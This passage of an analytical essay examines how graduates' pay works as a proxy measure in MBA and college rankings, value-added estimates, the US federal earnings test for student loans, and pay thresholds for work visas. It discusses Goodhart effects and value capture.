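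Finally, someone has to check the goal itself often enough to notice when it stops improving. The reward-model experiments used the gold score for this. Education has no equivalent, so a designer who ranks degrees by salary would have to look at other evidence, such as what graduates can do and how they judge their course some years later, and give salary less weight when those results get worse.

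## University rankings based on graduates' pay

The imaginary course adviser that ranks degrees by salary has had real counterparts. In 2019 the College Scorecard website listed colleges from highest to lowest salary by default (Mabel, Libassi and Hurwitz, 2019, *The Value of Using Early-Career Earnings Data in the College Scorecard*). Newspapers and magazines usually combine pay with other measures in their rankings. The best-known example is the Global MBA Ranking of 100 full-time business degrees, which the Financial Times publishes every February. People often take an MBA in the hope of a better-paid job, so if pay is a fair measure of any degree, it should be for this one.

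### How the Financial Times ranks MBAs

A school can enter the *Financial Times* MBA ranking if one of two international bodies has accredited it and its first MBA class graduated at least three years earlier. For the 2026 edition, the newspaper surveyed people who finished their MBA in 2022, according to MBA Grad Schools' *Financial Times Ranks the Best MBA Programs for 2026* (2026). The newspaper combined their answers with those from the two previous surveys.

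The ranking has 21 criteria. Eight come from the alumni survey and carry 56 percent of the weight, according to MIT News' *Financial Times ranks MIT Sloan No. 1 in 2026 Global MBA Ranking*. Data from the schools carries 34 percent, and research by their staff carries the other 10 percent. *Should You Trust the Financial Times Global MBA Ranking 2026?* (Gandhi, 2026), written for a company that coaches MBA applicants, lists every weight.

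| What the newspaper scores | Number of criteria | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Pay three years after the degree | 1 | 16% |
| Rise in pay since before the degree | 1 | 16% |
| Value for money | 1 | 5% |
| Other answers from alumni, such as career progress and aims achieved | 5 | 19% |
| Gender and nationality of students, staff and board | 6 | 14% |
| Other school data, such as staff with doctorates and carbon footprint | 6 | 20% |
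| Research | 1 | 10% |

Value for money also depends on pay. The newspaper divides average pay after three years by the full cost of the degree, including the earnings a student gives up, according to Access MBA, which runs recruitment fairs for business schools. Pay therefore affects 37 percent of the score.

Before comparing salaries, the newspaper adjusts them for purchasing power parity (PPP), meaning what money buys in the country where each graduate works. In an example from *P-P-P pick up a better ranking* (Hawkings, 2025), the adjustment raises a Mumbai graduate's salary from the equivalent of $30,000 to $90,000 or more, close to the $100,000 of a graduate in London. This is reasonable for comparing how well the two graduates live, but it does not help the Mumbai graduate repay a loan in dollars. It also uses one price level for the whole of India, although Mumbai is expensive.

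Adjusted figures are easy to misread. In 2026 the Indian Institute of Management in Ahmedabad had adjusted average alumni pay of $229,074, the fifth-highest in the world and more than London Business School's. In *10 Biggest Surprises In The Financial Times 2026 MBA Ranking*, Byrne and Schmitt (2026) take this as a sign that employers pay a premium for its graduates. But the business school news site Poets&Quants (2020) reported that the median starting salary there was only $27,951 in 2019. Three years of raises cannot explain most of that difference.

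The rise in pay is a better measure in one respect, because it compares graduates with their own earlier earnings and so partly adjusts for differences in whom schools admit. However, it is published as a percentage, which favors schools whose students start on low pay. The Indian School of Business came first with a rise of 248 percent, to $201,712, while Harvard's was 105 percent, to $259,874. These figures imply gains of roughly $144,000 and $133,000, which are much closer than the percentages. Some of each gain would also have come without the degree, since people in their late twenties tend to get raises.

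To combine criteria with different units, the newspaper uses Z-scores. A school's Z-score is its distance from the average of all schools, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the schools vary:

total score = sum over all criteria of weight × (school's figure − average) / standard deviation

A school whose graduates' pay is one standard deviation above average gains 0.16 points. Its share of staff with doctorates, which has a weight of 5 percent, would have to be 3.2 standard deviations above average to add as much. The newspaper then ranks the schools by total score, and small differences in score can span many places. Hawkings notes that in the newspaper's 2025 ranking of management master's degrees, one tier of similar schools ran from 38th place to 78th.

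This helps explain why schools move so much in the rankings. In the 2026 MBA ranking, 23 of the 90 returning programmes rose or fell by at least ten places (Byrne, 2026, *2026 Financial Times MBA Ranking*). Few schools' teaching can have changed that much in a year, and the newest graduates surveyed had left more than three years earlier.

### Who answers the survey

The newspaper drops a school unless at least 20 percent of the graduates it surveys reply, with a minimum of 20 replies. In 2026 it received 6,265 replies, a response rate of 33 percent. Columbia and Bocconi in Milan, ranked second and fourth the year before, received too few replies and dropped off the list. Stanford had received too few in 2025 and chose not to take part in 2026. A spokesperson said that supplying the data was no longer worth the time and effort.

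A school missing from the ranking one year can return to the top the next. According to BlueSky Thinking's *MIT Sloan is #1 in FT MBA Ranking 2026*, the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School was first in 2022, absent in 2023 because too few alumni replied, and first again in 2024. Absences also change the order of the remaining schools. When MIT took first place in 2026, the ranking didn't include Columbia, which had the second-highest pay of any school in 2025.

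Andrew Jack, the newspaper's global education editor, defended the process to Byrne and Schmitt. The newspaper sends alumni several reminders, tells schools their response rates every week, and lets schools send their own reminders. A minimum response rate is sensible because a handful of replies could give a very misleading average, but meeting it doesn't make the replies representative. Suppose a school has 100 graduates, half earning $250,000 and half $150,000, so the true average is $200,000. If 20 of the higher earners and 10 of the lower earners reply, the 30 percent response rate easily meets the minimum, but the reported average is about $217,000.

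Alumni may also exaggerate their pay, since a higher rank makes their own degree look better. Byrne is suspicious of Esade, a Spanish school that rose from 34th to 7th in five years. Its graduates started on $100,100 on average and reported $206,389 three years later, while pay at Cornell rose by only 32 percent. However, only the later figures include the PPP adjustment, which raises the figures for the many Esade graduates who work in Spain or Latin America, so the comparison cannot show that anyone exaggerated. Esade attributes its rise to closer contact with its alumni. At a 2025 conference of mostly European business school administrators, participants' most common criticism of rankings was that schools can too easily influence or game them, which shows distrust but doesn't establish that schools cheat.

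The newspaper also asks alumni how satisfied they are with their degree, which is arguably a measure closer to the goal, but it gives the answer no weight in the ranking. In 2024 Stanford's alumni had the highest pay and the highest satisfaction score (9.98 out of 10) of any school, but Stanford ranked 23rd. MIT ranked first in 2026, although its satisfaction score had fallen from 9.51 in 2022 to 9.03. Satisfaction has its own weaknesses as a measure, since graduates have usually attended only one business school and judge it against what they expected.

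### Why average pay says little about teaching

Ranking colleges by graduates' average pay can place one above another that teaches equally well, because their students chose different subjects. *Understanding Variation in Post-College Earnings* (Bloem, Hu and Hurwitz, 2025) gives typical US pay five years after graduation as $47,094 for people who studied teacher education and $86,695 for those who studied finance. Suppose that graduates in each field earn these amounts whichever of two colleges they attended. At the first college, 70% of graduates studied teacher education and 30% studied finance, and at the second the proportions are reversed.

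| | Average pay | Median pay |
|---|---|---|
| 70 teachers, 30 in finance | $58,974 | $47,094 |
| 30 teachers, 70 in finance | $74,815 | $86,695 |

The gap in average pay is nearly $16,000, although neither college does more for a given student. The gap in median pay, which the Scorecard shows, is almost $40,000. It is larger because the median graduate of one college is a teacher and the median graduate of the other works in finance. (Real pay varies within each field, which would make this gap smaller.) The first college would have to raise every graduate's pay by 27 percent to match the second's average through better teaching alone.

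Students' backgrounds and a college's location have similar effects. Mabel and colleagues at the College Board, which runs the SAT entrance exam, studied median earnings ten years after students enrolled at 1,371 public and non-profit four-year colleges. Admission rates, test scores, family income, local rents, subject mix and similar factors together accounted for more than three quarters of the differences in earnings between colleges. After allowing for the other factors, subject mix alone explained over 30 percent of the remaining differences.

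Adjusting for all these factors moved more than 70 percent of colleges by at least 10 percentiles in the ranking. A move of 10 percentiles could put a college from the middle of the list above 60 percent of the others, or above only 40 percent.

The safer conclusion from the study is that unadjusted pay figures do not separate a college's own effect on pay from the effects of whom it admits and what they study. The study does not show that colleges themselves account for less than a quarter of the differences in pay, because selective colleges may also be better at raising earnings, and adjusting for selectivity removes that benefit along with the advantages students brought with them. Bloem and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Lovenheim and Smith, which concluded that attending a more selective college does raise pay, with few exceptions.

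Even a perfect adjustment would not settle whose pay to compare. Bloem and colleagues ranked about 1,400 colleges by median pay ten years after entry, then by pay at the 90th percentile, the level that only the top tenth exceed. Nearly 40 percent of colleges moved by more than 150 places between the two rankings, and more than 200 colleges moved by more than 300 places. They also found almost no relationship between selectivity and pay among colleges that admit more than 40 percent of applicants, but a steep one among more selective colleges. The relationship was strong in computer science and economics and nearly absent in nursing and social work.

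Lash, the former president of Hampshire College, complained of a problem that arises when graduates choose public service or further study. The Financial Times's published method avoids part of this problem by leaving government and charity salaries out of its averages. A school therefore doesn't fall in the ranking because its graduates take such jobs, but it doesn't rise either, however much good they do. The Scorecard leaves out people who are still enrolled anywhere, so a future surgeon isn't counted while at medical school and may be counted soon afterwards as a modestly paid trainee.

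### Value-added measures

A value-added measure is an estimate of what an institution contributes to an outcome, after allowing for who enrolled. Rothwell and Kulkarni (2015), in *Beyond College Rankings*, produced one of the best known for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. They used regression, a statistical method that finds how an outcome varies with several factors at once, to predict each college's pay:

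ln(predicted pay) = *a* + *b* × students + *c* × type of college + *d* × location

value added = ln(actual pay) − ln(predicted pay)

Here "students" includes maths test scores, age, sex, race and the amount of aid for poor students. "Location" covers local prices and the state. The pay data came from people with at least ten years' experience who had entered their salaries on PayScale's website.

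Graduates of the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) had predicted pay of $77,129 and actual pay of $126,200, which is 64 percent more. Rothwell and Kulkarni report the difference in logarithms, 0.49, as value added of 49 percent. The method also identified colleges that prestige rankings tend to miss. Graduates of Marietta College in Ohio earned $93,100, well below graduates of the best-known colleges, but similar students would typically have earned only $62,795.

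This corrects several faults of raw pay. A college no longer ranks lower merely because it admits more women or poorer students, or because it is in a cheap town. But the Brookings measure does not fix the problem in the example of the teachers and the financiers. Rothwell and Kulkarni deliberately leave subject mix out of the prediction because they count a well-paid curriculum as part of a college's quality. If the two colleges have similar students and locations, predicted pay for both might be about $66,900, and the one that trains teachers would get a value added of roughly −13 percent. At Caltech, subject mix, its emphasis on science and technology, and the market value of alumni's skills account for 81 percent of the value added.

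There is a case for leaving subject mix out of the adjustment, since colleges decide what to teach, and a student with no preference between subjects may want to know what a college's usual mix leads to. But the figure is misleading for a student who has already decided to teach. Mabel and colleagues adjust for subject mix, so the two colleges would score the same.

No version of these rankings can adjust for student traits that nobody has measured. At Colgate University in New York State, 59 percent of the value added came from what Rothwell and Kulkarni call "x factors", which they say may include good teaching but also students' ambition. If ambitious people choose Colgate, the college gets credit for ambition they already had. Test scores still have a correlation of 0.56 with the value-added measure for pay, compared with 0.76 for pay itself. This may be because strong students choose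 colleges that teach well, or because the adjustment misses part of their advantage. Data on whole colleges cannot be used to tell which, and Rothwell and Kulkarni would have preferred records of individual students.

Later rankings have added the price of the degree. Third Way, a think tank in Washington, divides a degree's cost by the extra pay it brings. If a degree costs $50,000 and graduates earn $25,000 a year more than people who only finished high school, it pays for itself in two years. The website Degreechoices then adjusts that time by comparing graduates' pay with pay for graduates of similar colleges. If they earn 120 percent as much, it divides the two years by 1.2 to get 1.67. David Levy, who designed that method, and the historian Harvey Graff describe it in an article republished by Georgetown CEW, a research centre on education and work. They admit that the adjustment is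 "essentially arbitrary", and add that using early pay undervalues subjects whose graduates' earnings grow slowly.

All these measures still use pay as the outcome. They give a better estimate of how much a college raises its graduates' salaries, but not of whether those graduates do useful work or got a good education. Rothwell and Kulkarni warn against allocating public money on such results alone. *Navigating the College-to-Career* (2021) goes further than they would by proposing a minimum value-added standard that programmes must meet to receive public funds.

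### How institutions respond

The best evidence on how institutions respond to rankings comes from rankings that do not use pay. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder conducted more than 200 interviews, mostly at American law schools, for their book *Engines of Anxiety* (2016). The schools were under pressure from the U.S. News & World Report ranking, which counted entrance test scores, reputation and graduates' employment. Administrators described moving scholarship money from students who needed it to applicants with high scores. Some schools placed weaker applicants in part-time courses, since the ranking did not count part-time students' scores at the time, and some gave their own unemployed graduates temporary jobs.

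Interviews cannot show how common each practice was, but the interviewees had little reason to invent such unflattering accounts, and the schools' later behaviour is consistent with what they said. Harvard and Yale law schools withdrew from the U.S. News ranking in 2022. *The Role & Rule of Rankings* (Depo, 2024) reports that Harvard was worried about the ranking's effect on social diversity and need-based aid.

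Some institutions have also supplied false data. In 2021 a federal jury convicted Moshe Porat, a former dean of Temple University's business school in Philadelphia, of fraud over figures sent to U.S. News, including the share of students who had taken an entrance exam. U.S. News had ranked the school's online MBA first for several years in a row. In 2022 Columbia University admitted giving the magazine wrong figures for class sizes and lecturers' qualifications, after one of its mathematicians questioned them. Neither case involved graduates' pay, which is harder for a college to falsify when the figures come from tax records, as they do in the Scorecard.

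Colleges have reasons to respond to pay measures in similar ways. In the example above, the college with 70 teachers could raise its average by $5,900 by teaching well enough that every graduate earned 10 percent more. It could also do so by moving 15 of every hundred places from teaching to finance, which would probably be easier. Moving places would be a causal Goodhart failure, because the average would rise without the college teaching any better. Some states add a financial incentive. Mabel and colleagues report that Florida, Texas and Tennessee base part of their college funding on graduates' earnings and job placement, and Rothwell and Kulkarni report that Florida rewards public colleges for producing more graduates in high-demand subjects.

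A college could also select applicants who look likely to earn a lot. Levy and Graff argue that rankings built on Scorecard data discourage colleges from recruiting disadvantaged students, because the data does not separate earnings by race. The incentive is real, but they offer no figures showing that any college has changed its admissions because of it. The example of the law schools makes it plausible that colleges would, but much less is known about how often they have done so to improve their pay figures.

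Schools can work out which changes would raise their rank. In *Cracking the rankings Part (i)* (2011), Nathan Proudlove of Manchester Business School used published data to reconstruct the Financial Times' MBA ranking calculations very closely, and suggested that managers could use the results in strategic decisions. A school could use them to find its real weaknesses or the easiest way to move up the ranking.

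Applicants seem to put less pressure on colleges than critics of rankings assume, at least over undergraduate pay data. After the Scorecard published earnings in 2015, students sent more SAT scores to colleges with higher reported earnings, but the data had little effect on where they enrolled. Education Next's *Should We Abandon College Scorecard?* reports that a similar website for Virginia, which listed pay by subject, had no measurable effect on which college or field students chose. Business schools probably face more pressure, since Hawkings reports that rankings are among the main tools applicants use to shortlist schools. Funding formulas that use pay data affect colleges even if applicants never look at the figures.

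### Value capture

A ranking can also change what people want, which the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value capture. Someone whose values are rich and hard to put into words enters a setting that offers a simple version of them, usually a number, and starts making decisions based on that version instead. For example, a person may start wearing a step counter to become healthier and end up caring mainly about the number of steps.

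Nguyen draws on Espeland and Sauder's study of law schools, and returns to it in his book *The Score* (2026). Before the rankings, applicants had to work out what they wanted from a legal education, because schools differed in their aims and nobody had put them in a single order. Once the rankings existed, many applicants chose the highest-ranked school that admitted them. Nguyen argues that these applicants not only rely on a ranking that may be inaccurate, but also miss the process through which they would have discovered what they cared about.

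Value capture changes a person's goal, which Goodhart's law does not require. A dean who despises the ranking but cuts aid to poor students to climb it is under optimisation pressure and still has the old goal. Value capture has happened once the dean believes that a good law school is simply a highly ranked one. This is harder to correct, because nobody still sees the difference between a high rank and a good school. In the earlier example of a college that spends all its staff time on raising pay, an auditor who had come to define value as pay would be satisfied too.

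It's hard to tell from behaviour alone whether a measure has replaced someone's own values. In experiments by Wiswall and Zafar, described by Mabel and colleagues, New York University students who saw public earnings data changed their forecasts of their own pay at age 30 by $13,000 on average. They also became more likely to choose subjects outside the humanities. This could be the beginning of value capture, or the students may always have cared about money and were correcting mistaken beliefs about pay. Other studies in the same review found that students choose subjects partly for the pay but more for enjoyment and ability, which suggests that salary does not dominate most students' decisions.

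### The case for publishing pay

The makers of pay rankings reply that students want this information and are bad at guessing it. In a 2014 survey of new students at four-year colleges, cited by Rothwell and Kulkarni, 86 percent called getting a better job a very important reason to attend, and two thirds agreed that the chief benefit of college is increased earning power. In a sample of community college students in California, more than half ranked broad groups of subjects incorrectly by pay.

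Choosing the wrong course is costly for students who borrow. Graduates of a master's degree at New York University's film school earned less than $30,000 on average and owed an average of nearly $166,000, according to Money, a personal finance magazine. The Wall Street Journal found that graduates of 15 percent of programmes owed more than their first year's salary. An applicant to the film school may still decide that the course is worth it, but would surely want to see its pay and debt figures first. That is a reason to publish these figures for each programme, but a much weaker reason to publish a single list of the best colleges, which would average the film school's figures with those of the rest of the university.

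In Young's *Judging Colleges by How Much Recent Graduates Earn Is a Misleading Metric* (2019), Sandy Baum, an economist at the Urban Institute, also objects to treating social work as worthless because it pays badly, but accepts that graduates have to support themselves. Baum suggests comparing pay for the same subject at different colleges. This removes the distortion caused by subject mix, but not the effects of location or students' backgrounds.

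Such comparisons won't help everyone. Education Next's *Making College Earnings Data Work for Students* estimates that only 36 percent of final-year high school students in Virginia could use pay data to tell apart programmes in their subject at two or more colleges, because grades, distance and interests limit their options. Among those considering only nearby community colleges, the share was 4 percent. Students with one affordable college nearby can still use the figures to compare subjects, or to decide how much they can safely borrow.

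## Pay thresholds for student loans and work visas

Any rise in graduates' pay can improve a course's position in a ranking, but under a threshold a rise matters only if it crosses the line. Suppose a government lends only to students on courses whose graduates typically earn at least $35,000. A college then gains nothing by raising its graduates' pay from $60,000 to $70,000, or from $20,000 to $30,000, but it gains a lot by raising it from $34,500 to $35,000. Colleges therefore have the strongest incentive to raise pay on courses near the line. Errors in the pay figures also do their harm there, because students can lose their loans over a $1,000 error when the figure is $34,500, but not when it is $60,000.

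A low threshold selects only mildly, and mild selection can work tolerably well even with a poor proxy. Most courses are far above the line, so their colleges have no reason to distort anything. But two courses whose graduates' pay differs by a few dollars can get completely different treatment.

### How the US earnings test works

Congress created the earnings test in July 2025 for college degrees and graduate certificates. In its final rule of 1 July 2026, the U.S. Department of Education (2026) extended the test to undergraduate certificates, which the law had left out. A programme that fails repeatedly loses access to Direct Loans, the main federal student loans.

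For each programme, the department calculates median earnings in the fourth tax year after graduates finished, counting only those who received federal grants or loans. It excludes graduates who had no paid work that year or were studying again. The figures come from tax records and include wages and net income from self-employment.

For an undergraduate programme, the benchmark is the median earnings of working people aged 25 to 34 who have only a high school diploma. The department uses the figure for the college's state, or the national figure if fewer than half of the college's students come from that state. For a graduate programme, the benchmark is based on people with only a bachelor's degree. According to *The Limited Impact of New Federal Earnings-Based Accountability Rules*, from American University's PEER Center, it is the lowest of three medians: all such graduates in the state,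 those in the state who studied the same field, and those nationwide who studied that field.

For some combinations of state and field, the census survey behind the benchmarks includes too few people to give a reliable median. The department estimates that this affects about 2,650 graduate programmes. It sets their state-and-field benchmark at one dollar, so programmes at colleges with mostly in-state students cannot fail.

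A programme loses access to student loans if it fails in two of any three consecutive years. The department will make the first calculation in early 2027, using the 2025 earnings of people who finished in 2020–21. Programmes that fail in both 2027 and 2028 can lose access from the 2028–29 academic year, according to the U.S. Department of Education's *Trump Administration Implements Accountability Provisions of the Working Families Tax Cuts Act* (2026). Most of the rule takes legal effect only in July 2027, but *Washington Update*, published by NAICU, an association of private non-profit colleges, found no sign that this had changed the timetable.

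After a programme's first failure, the college must warn current and prospective students. It can then close the programme in an orderly way, keep it running and hope it passes, or withdraw it from the loan scheme for at least five years. Withdrawing it protects its students' Pell Grants, the federal grants for low-income students. Otherwise, those grants are at risk if failed programmes account for more than half of the college's aided students or aid money. The American Council on Education's *ED Finalizes Rule Tying Federal Aid to Graduate Earnings* reports that officials expect this "parachute option" to protect Pell Grants in roughly 600 religious programmes.

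To stop a college from closing a failed programme and reopening it under a new name, the department bars the college for two years from listing any programme that has the same four-digit subject code and leads to any of the same occupations. It also refused a request to exclude a closed programme's graduates from its successor's figures, because colleges could have used the exclusion to escape the test.

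Suppose a drama degree had 40 federally aided graduates in 2020–21. In 2025, five are back at university and three have no paid work, which leaves 32 whose earnings count. The 16th-lowest earner makes $33,000 and the 17th makes $35,000, so the median is $34,000. The college draws most of its students from other states, so the degree is held to a national benchmark. Liberal Arts Ledger's *The Earnings Test*, a newsletter post that simulates the test, puts that benchmark at $34,808. Ignoring inflation, the degree fails by $808.

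The median depends only on the people in the middle, so the degree would still fail if the best-paid graduate's salary doubled or the worst-paid graduate's rose from $10,000 to $30,000. But if the worst-paid graduate stopped working, the department would drop that person from the calculation. The median of the remaining 31 would be $35,000, and the degree would pass.

### Who is projected to fail

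Projections of the share of programmes that will fail the earnings test range from 1 to 6 percent. The U.S. Department of Education's *Estimated Impact of the Program Level Earnings Test* (2026) projects that about 6 percent of programmes, with some 650,000 students, will fail. The HEA Group's *New Earnings Test Data* puts the figure at 2 percent of degree programmes, and Third Way's *Earning Their Keep* puts it at 1 percent of all programmes that face the test. The PEER Center's latest count, from November 2026, is about 689,000 students in programmes projected to fail, or 3.5 percent of federal aid recipients (Blake, 2026, *Updated ED Data Shows Earnings Test Could Impact More Students*). About 339,000 of them have federal loans (Farrington, 2026, *689,000 Students In Programs Projected To Fail New Federal Earnings Test*), so around half have no federal loan to lose.

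Much of the disagreement is about what to count. Undergraduate certificates fail far more often than degrees, and the HEA Group's figure of 2 percent excludes them. *How Do College Programs Measure Up Against the One Big Beautiful Bill*, an earlier brief from the PEER Center, put the share of students in failing programmes at just under 4 percent with these certificates and 1.8 percent without them.

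The totals also differ. The department's 650,000 students were 4.6 percent of its total, which implies about 14 million students, while the PEER Center's figures imply nearly 20 million. The most likely reason is that the department counted only students in programmes with published earnings. Kelchen notes in *Key Takeaways from the Negotiated Rulemaking Data Release* that 49,860 programmes had enough data and 2,964 of them failed. Third Way starts from more than 122,000 programmes. Nobody can project that a programme will fail without knowing its graduates' earnings, so including thousands of small programmes with no data in the total lowers the failure rate.

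The benchmarks have also changed. In October 2026 the PEER Center counted 488,900 students in failing programmes. The department then corrected errors in the benchmark data that had made as many as 196 programmes look as if they would pass, and the count rose by 41 percent without any change in anyone's pay. The number of students in failing bachelor's programmes nearly doubled, from 30,697 to 59,960, though this is still under 1 percent of bachelor's students who receive aid.

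In the October figures, 13.7 percent of aided students at for-profit colleges were in failing programmes, compared with 2.3 percent at non-profit colleges and 0.8 percent at public ones. The differences between subjects are even larger. The table gives some of the department's January estimates, which cover only programmes with enough data.

| Programme | Share of aided students in failing programmes |
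|---|---|
| Cosmetology, undergraduate certificate | 92.5% |
| Human development and family studies, undergraduate certificate | 77.2% |
| Mental and social health services, master's | 64.3% |
| Religious studies, bachelor's | 53.3% |
| Fine and studio arts, master's | 44.1% |
| All bachelor's degrees | 0.8% |

The test is easier to pass than the one it replaces, because the department now measures pay a year later and leaves out graduates who aren't working. The old test would have applied only to certificates and for-profit colleges. Overall, the department expects more students to attend programmes that qualify for aid, at a cost of $1.5 billion in loans and $8.8 billion in Pell Grants over ten years. The PEER Center complains that the test affects only a "thin slice" of higher education and gives most programmes little reason to improve. That fairly describes any low threshold. Raising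 the threshold would put pressure on more colleges, but the faults of using pay as a proxy would then affect many more courses.

### How chance can fail a small programme

A small group's median pay goes up and down by luck. Liberal Arts Ledger simulated this with a spread of earnings based on national data, running 100,000 trials for each size of programme. The approximate size of the error, as a fraction of the true median, is

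error ≈ 1.25 × σ / √*n*

where *n* is the number of graduates and σ (sigma), which the newsletter sets at 0.4585, measures how widely their pay varies. With 30 graduates, the smallest group the department will normally judge, the error is about 10 percent.

Suppose a programme's true median is $40,000, more than $5,000 above the benchmark. By this formula, a group of 30 has about a 9 percent chance of failing in any one year. Over five years, with a new group each year, the programme has a nearly 40 percent chance of failing at least once and having to send out warnings. Over the same five years, its chance of failing twice within three years and losing loans is only about 5 percent. A programme with a true median of $30,000 can also pass by luck, with about an 8 percent chance in a given year.

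The department relies on the two-in-three rule to protect programmes from a single bad year. The rule works well for large programmes but protects small ones less. If a programme has fewer than 30 graduates in a year, the department adds graduates from earlier years, so the same people count in several tests. If they happen to earn little, the programme can fail several times in a row. In the simulation, a programme with 50 graduates a year needs a true median $3,909 above the benchmark to keep its chance of losing loans within five years below 5 percent, while a programme with six graduates a year needs one $6,862 above.

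Pooling also creates a threshold in programme size. To have a 95 percent chance of no failure in five years, a programme with 30 graduates a year needs a true median of $44,214, but one with 29 needs only $41,232. Because 29 is just below the minimum size, the department has to add a second year of graduates, which roughly doubles the group and reduces the error.

The simulation pools up to five years of graduates, whereas the final rule pools four and then adds related programmes at the same college. A programme with six graduates a year would therefore be merged with related programmes, or not be tested if there were still fewer than 30 people. This makes the newsletter's figures for the smallest programmes only a rough guide. The newsletter also overstates its headline result, that 7.4 percent of programmes at 100 leading liberal arts colleges "should expect" a failure within five years.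 Only 1.1 percent are projected to fail. The others have a more than 5 percent chance of failing or of losing loans, so they may still be likely to pass. However, 78 percent of the programmes at these colleges have no published earnings, so their risk is unknown.

Commenters asked the department to judge only programmes with at least 50 or 100 graduates. The department replied that Congress had chosen 30, and that pooling until each group reached 100 would more than halve the number of programmes subject to the test. Some colleges could then have kept offering courses that led to low pay because the courses were small. This is a real drawback, but a larger minimum for withdrawing loans would have prevented some programmes from failing wrongly, and the results for smaller groups could still have been published as information.

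### Does the test protect students?

The argument for the test is that students repay their loans out of what they earn. Michael Itzkowitz, president of the HEA Group, told CBS News that people intuitively expect college graduates to earn more than people who did not go to college. Third Way adds that students who lose access to one programme can often find one nearby that leads to better pay. Pay is a much better proxy for the ability to repay a loan than for the quality of an education. A graduate who earns less than a typical high school graduate four years after finishing will probably struggle to repay even a modest loan.

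The earnings test does not measure how much graduates owe. The department dropped the previous rules' debt-to-earnings rate, which compared loan payments with income, so a programme with median pay of $36,000 can pass whether its graduates typically owe $5,000 or $50,000. The department replied that few programmes fail on debt alone, and that keeping the rate would have failed an extra 0.1 percent of programmes, with 0.3 percent of students. It also expects new limits on federal loans to reduce the problem. *How ED's Final Accountability and Transparency Rule Will Help Students* (2026), by IHEP, a research institute that supports the earnings test, criticises the department for requiring colleges to report less about students' borrowing.

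The cost of a degree matters most for people in modestly paid jobs. Knott (2026), in *How College Programs Fare on 2 Earnings Benchmarks*, reports that an analysis by the same institute found that most programmes for public service jobs such as teaching pass the earnings test but do less well when the test includes the cost of the degree.

The test also cannot show whether a programme made its students better off. If students would have earned $24,000 without a certificate and earn $32,000 with it, the programme fails despite raising their pay by a third. A programme whose students earn $40,000, when they would have earned $42,000 without it, still passes. To correct for this, commenters suggested a simple value-added measure that compared pay before and after the programme. The department pointed out that many students go straight from school and have no earlier pay to compare. Older students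 often enrol after a spell of unusually low earnings, so a later rise may only be a recovery. These are good reasons to reject that comparison, but the earnings of a typical high school graduate still do not show what each programme's students would otherwise have earned.

Hundreds of commenters objected that the test would harm fields whose value to society is greater than their pay, including child care, social work and ministry. Jonathan Zimmerman, a historian of education, objected more broadly, telling The Washington Times (2026) that college "isn't just a workforce development program". The department accepted that education has benefits beyond pay, but said nobody had offered a fair and consistent way to measure them. It could not tell, for example, whether electrical engineers have more social value than musicians. It also said Congress had given it no power to set lower benchmarks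 for particular fields.

The department is right that such measures are unreliable, since economists' estimates of spillovers by profession vary widely. But a test based only on pay in effect sets the benefit to others at zero for every field. The risk to students makes the department's reply stronger. A loan that a counsellor can't repay harms the counsellor, however much good the counselling does, and a grant or better pay would be a fairer way to support the work. But the test only takes the loan away. The department suggests that colleges, employers and states could respond by raising pay, but it can't make them, and if they don't, the field may train fewer people.

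Other commenters argued that a single benchmark for a whole state is unfair to colleges in poor rural areas. One cited Wyoming, where oil-field jobs that need only a high school diploma often start above $60,000. The department replied that the law requires state benchmarks, and that only two of the 86 Wyoming programmes with data would fail. It expects 3.9 percent of programmes in rural areas to fail, compared with 3.4 percent under the old rules. Location therefore seems to be a smaller problem than commenters feared, though these averages don't rule out harm to individual rural colleges just below the benchmark.

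Cosmetology schools objected that tax records leave out many of their graduates' tips. The department delayed the consequences of the test for 20 fields in which most workers report tips, until it can use earnings from 2026 or later. It expects workers to report more of their tips from that tax year, because a new deduction gives them less reason to hide them. But unreported tips explain only a small part of the low pay. One study that commenters cited puts them at about 8 percent of income, and the department found that adding 8 percent to cosmetologists' pay would cut their programmes' failure rate by only 8 or 9 percentage points. *Department of Education's Final Regulation Weakens Minimum Earnings Standard*, by the student debt campaign group TICAS, criticises the delay because the 20 fields contain 39 percent of all aided students in failing programmes. The delay could last up to four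 years for small programmes.

Part-time work may distort the results more than tips do. Tax records do not show hours, so the department cannot adjust for them. It says the effect should roughly cancel out because the graduates and the comparison group both include part-time workers. That is plausible for a typical programme, but not for one whose graduates work part-time unusually often. A reader of Liberal Arts Ledger noticed that two of the largest failing programmes in its data teach family studies at campuses of Brigham Young University, a Mormon institution, and wondered whether many of the graduates had married young and were not working. The results exclude graduates with no paid work, so early marriage could explain the failures only if many graduates had small part-time jobs.

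The department gives a similar reply about sex and race. It says that the benchmark includes men and women of all races, and cites research in which differences in who enrols do not affect graduates' earnings after adjusting for subject and state. But that research compares programmes in the same subject, so it doesn't address the objection that in a field such as child care, where nearly all graduates are women, the test compares women's pay with a benchmark that includes men's.

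### Salary as a test of migrants

Governments also use pay to decide who may work in their country. The H-1B visa lets US employers hire foreign graduates for specialised jobs. Most employers compete for 85,000 places a year, and a lottery decides who gets them when there are too many applicants. Until recently, every applicant in the lottery had the same chance. Under a rule that the Department of Homeland Security issued in December 2025, the number of entries an applicant gets depends on the wage level of the job offer, from one entry at the lowest of four official levels to four at the highest.

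Pay is meant to indicate skill in this system. The levels compare an offer with pay in the same occupation and area, so applicants aren't penalised for working in a lower-paid field or place. An experienced social worker in a small town can get four entries while a much better-paid junior programmer in San Francisco gets one. But pay within an occupation also rises with age and experience, so the system favours established workers over talented beginners. The department projected that the chance of selection would fall from about 30 percent to 15 percent at the lowest level and rise to about 61 percent at the highest.

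If the second wage level for a job starts at $90,000, an employer who raises an offer from $89,900 to $90,000 doubles the applicant's lottery entries for $100 a year, while a further $10,000 may add none. Employers therefore have a reason to set pay just above a threshold, and after a few years the wage levels may become a less accurate measure of skill. Universities and non-profit research organisations are exempt from the annual limit, so the lottery does not apply to many of the scientists whose pay most understates their value to others.

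In Britain, an employer who sponsors someone for a Skilled Worker visa must usually pay at least the higher of a general minimum and the going rate for the occupation. The Home Office raised the general minimum from £26,200 to £38,700 in April 2024 and to £41,700 in July 2025. It wants the minimum to select skilled people who will pay more in tax than they cost in public services, and to stop employers from using migrants to undercut local wages. Pay directly indicates how much income tax someone will owe, and a minimum is a reasonable guard against undercutting, but pay is a much looser measure of skill.

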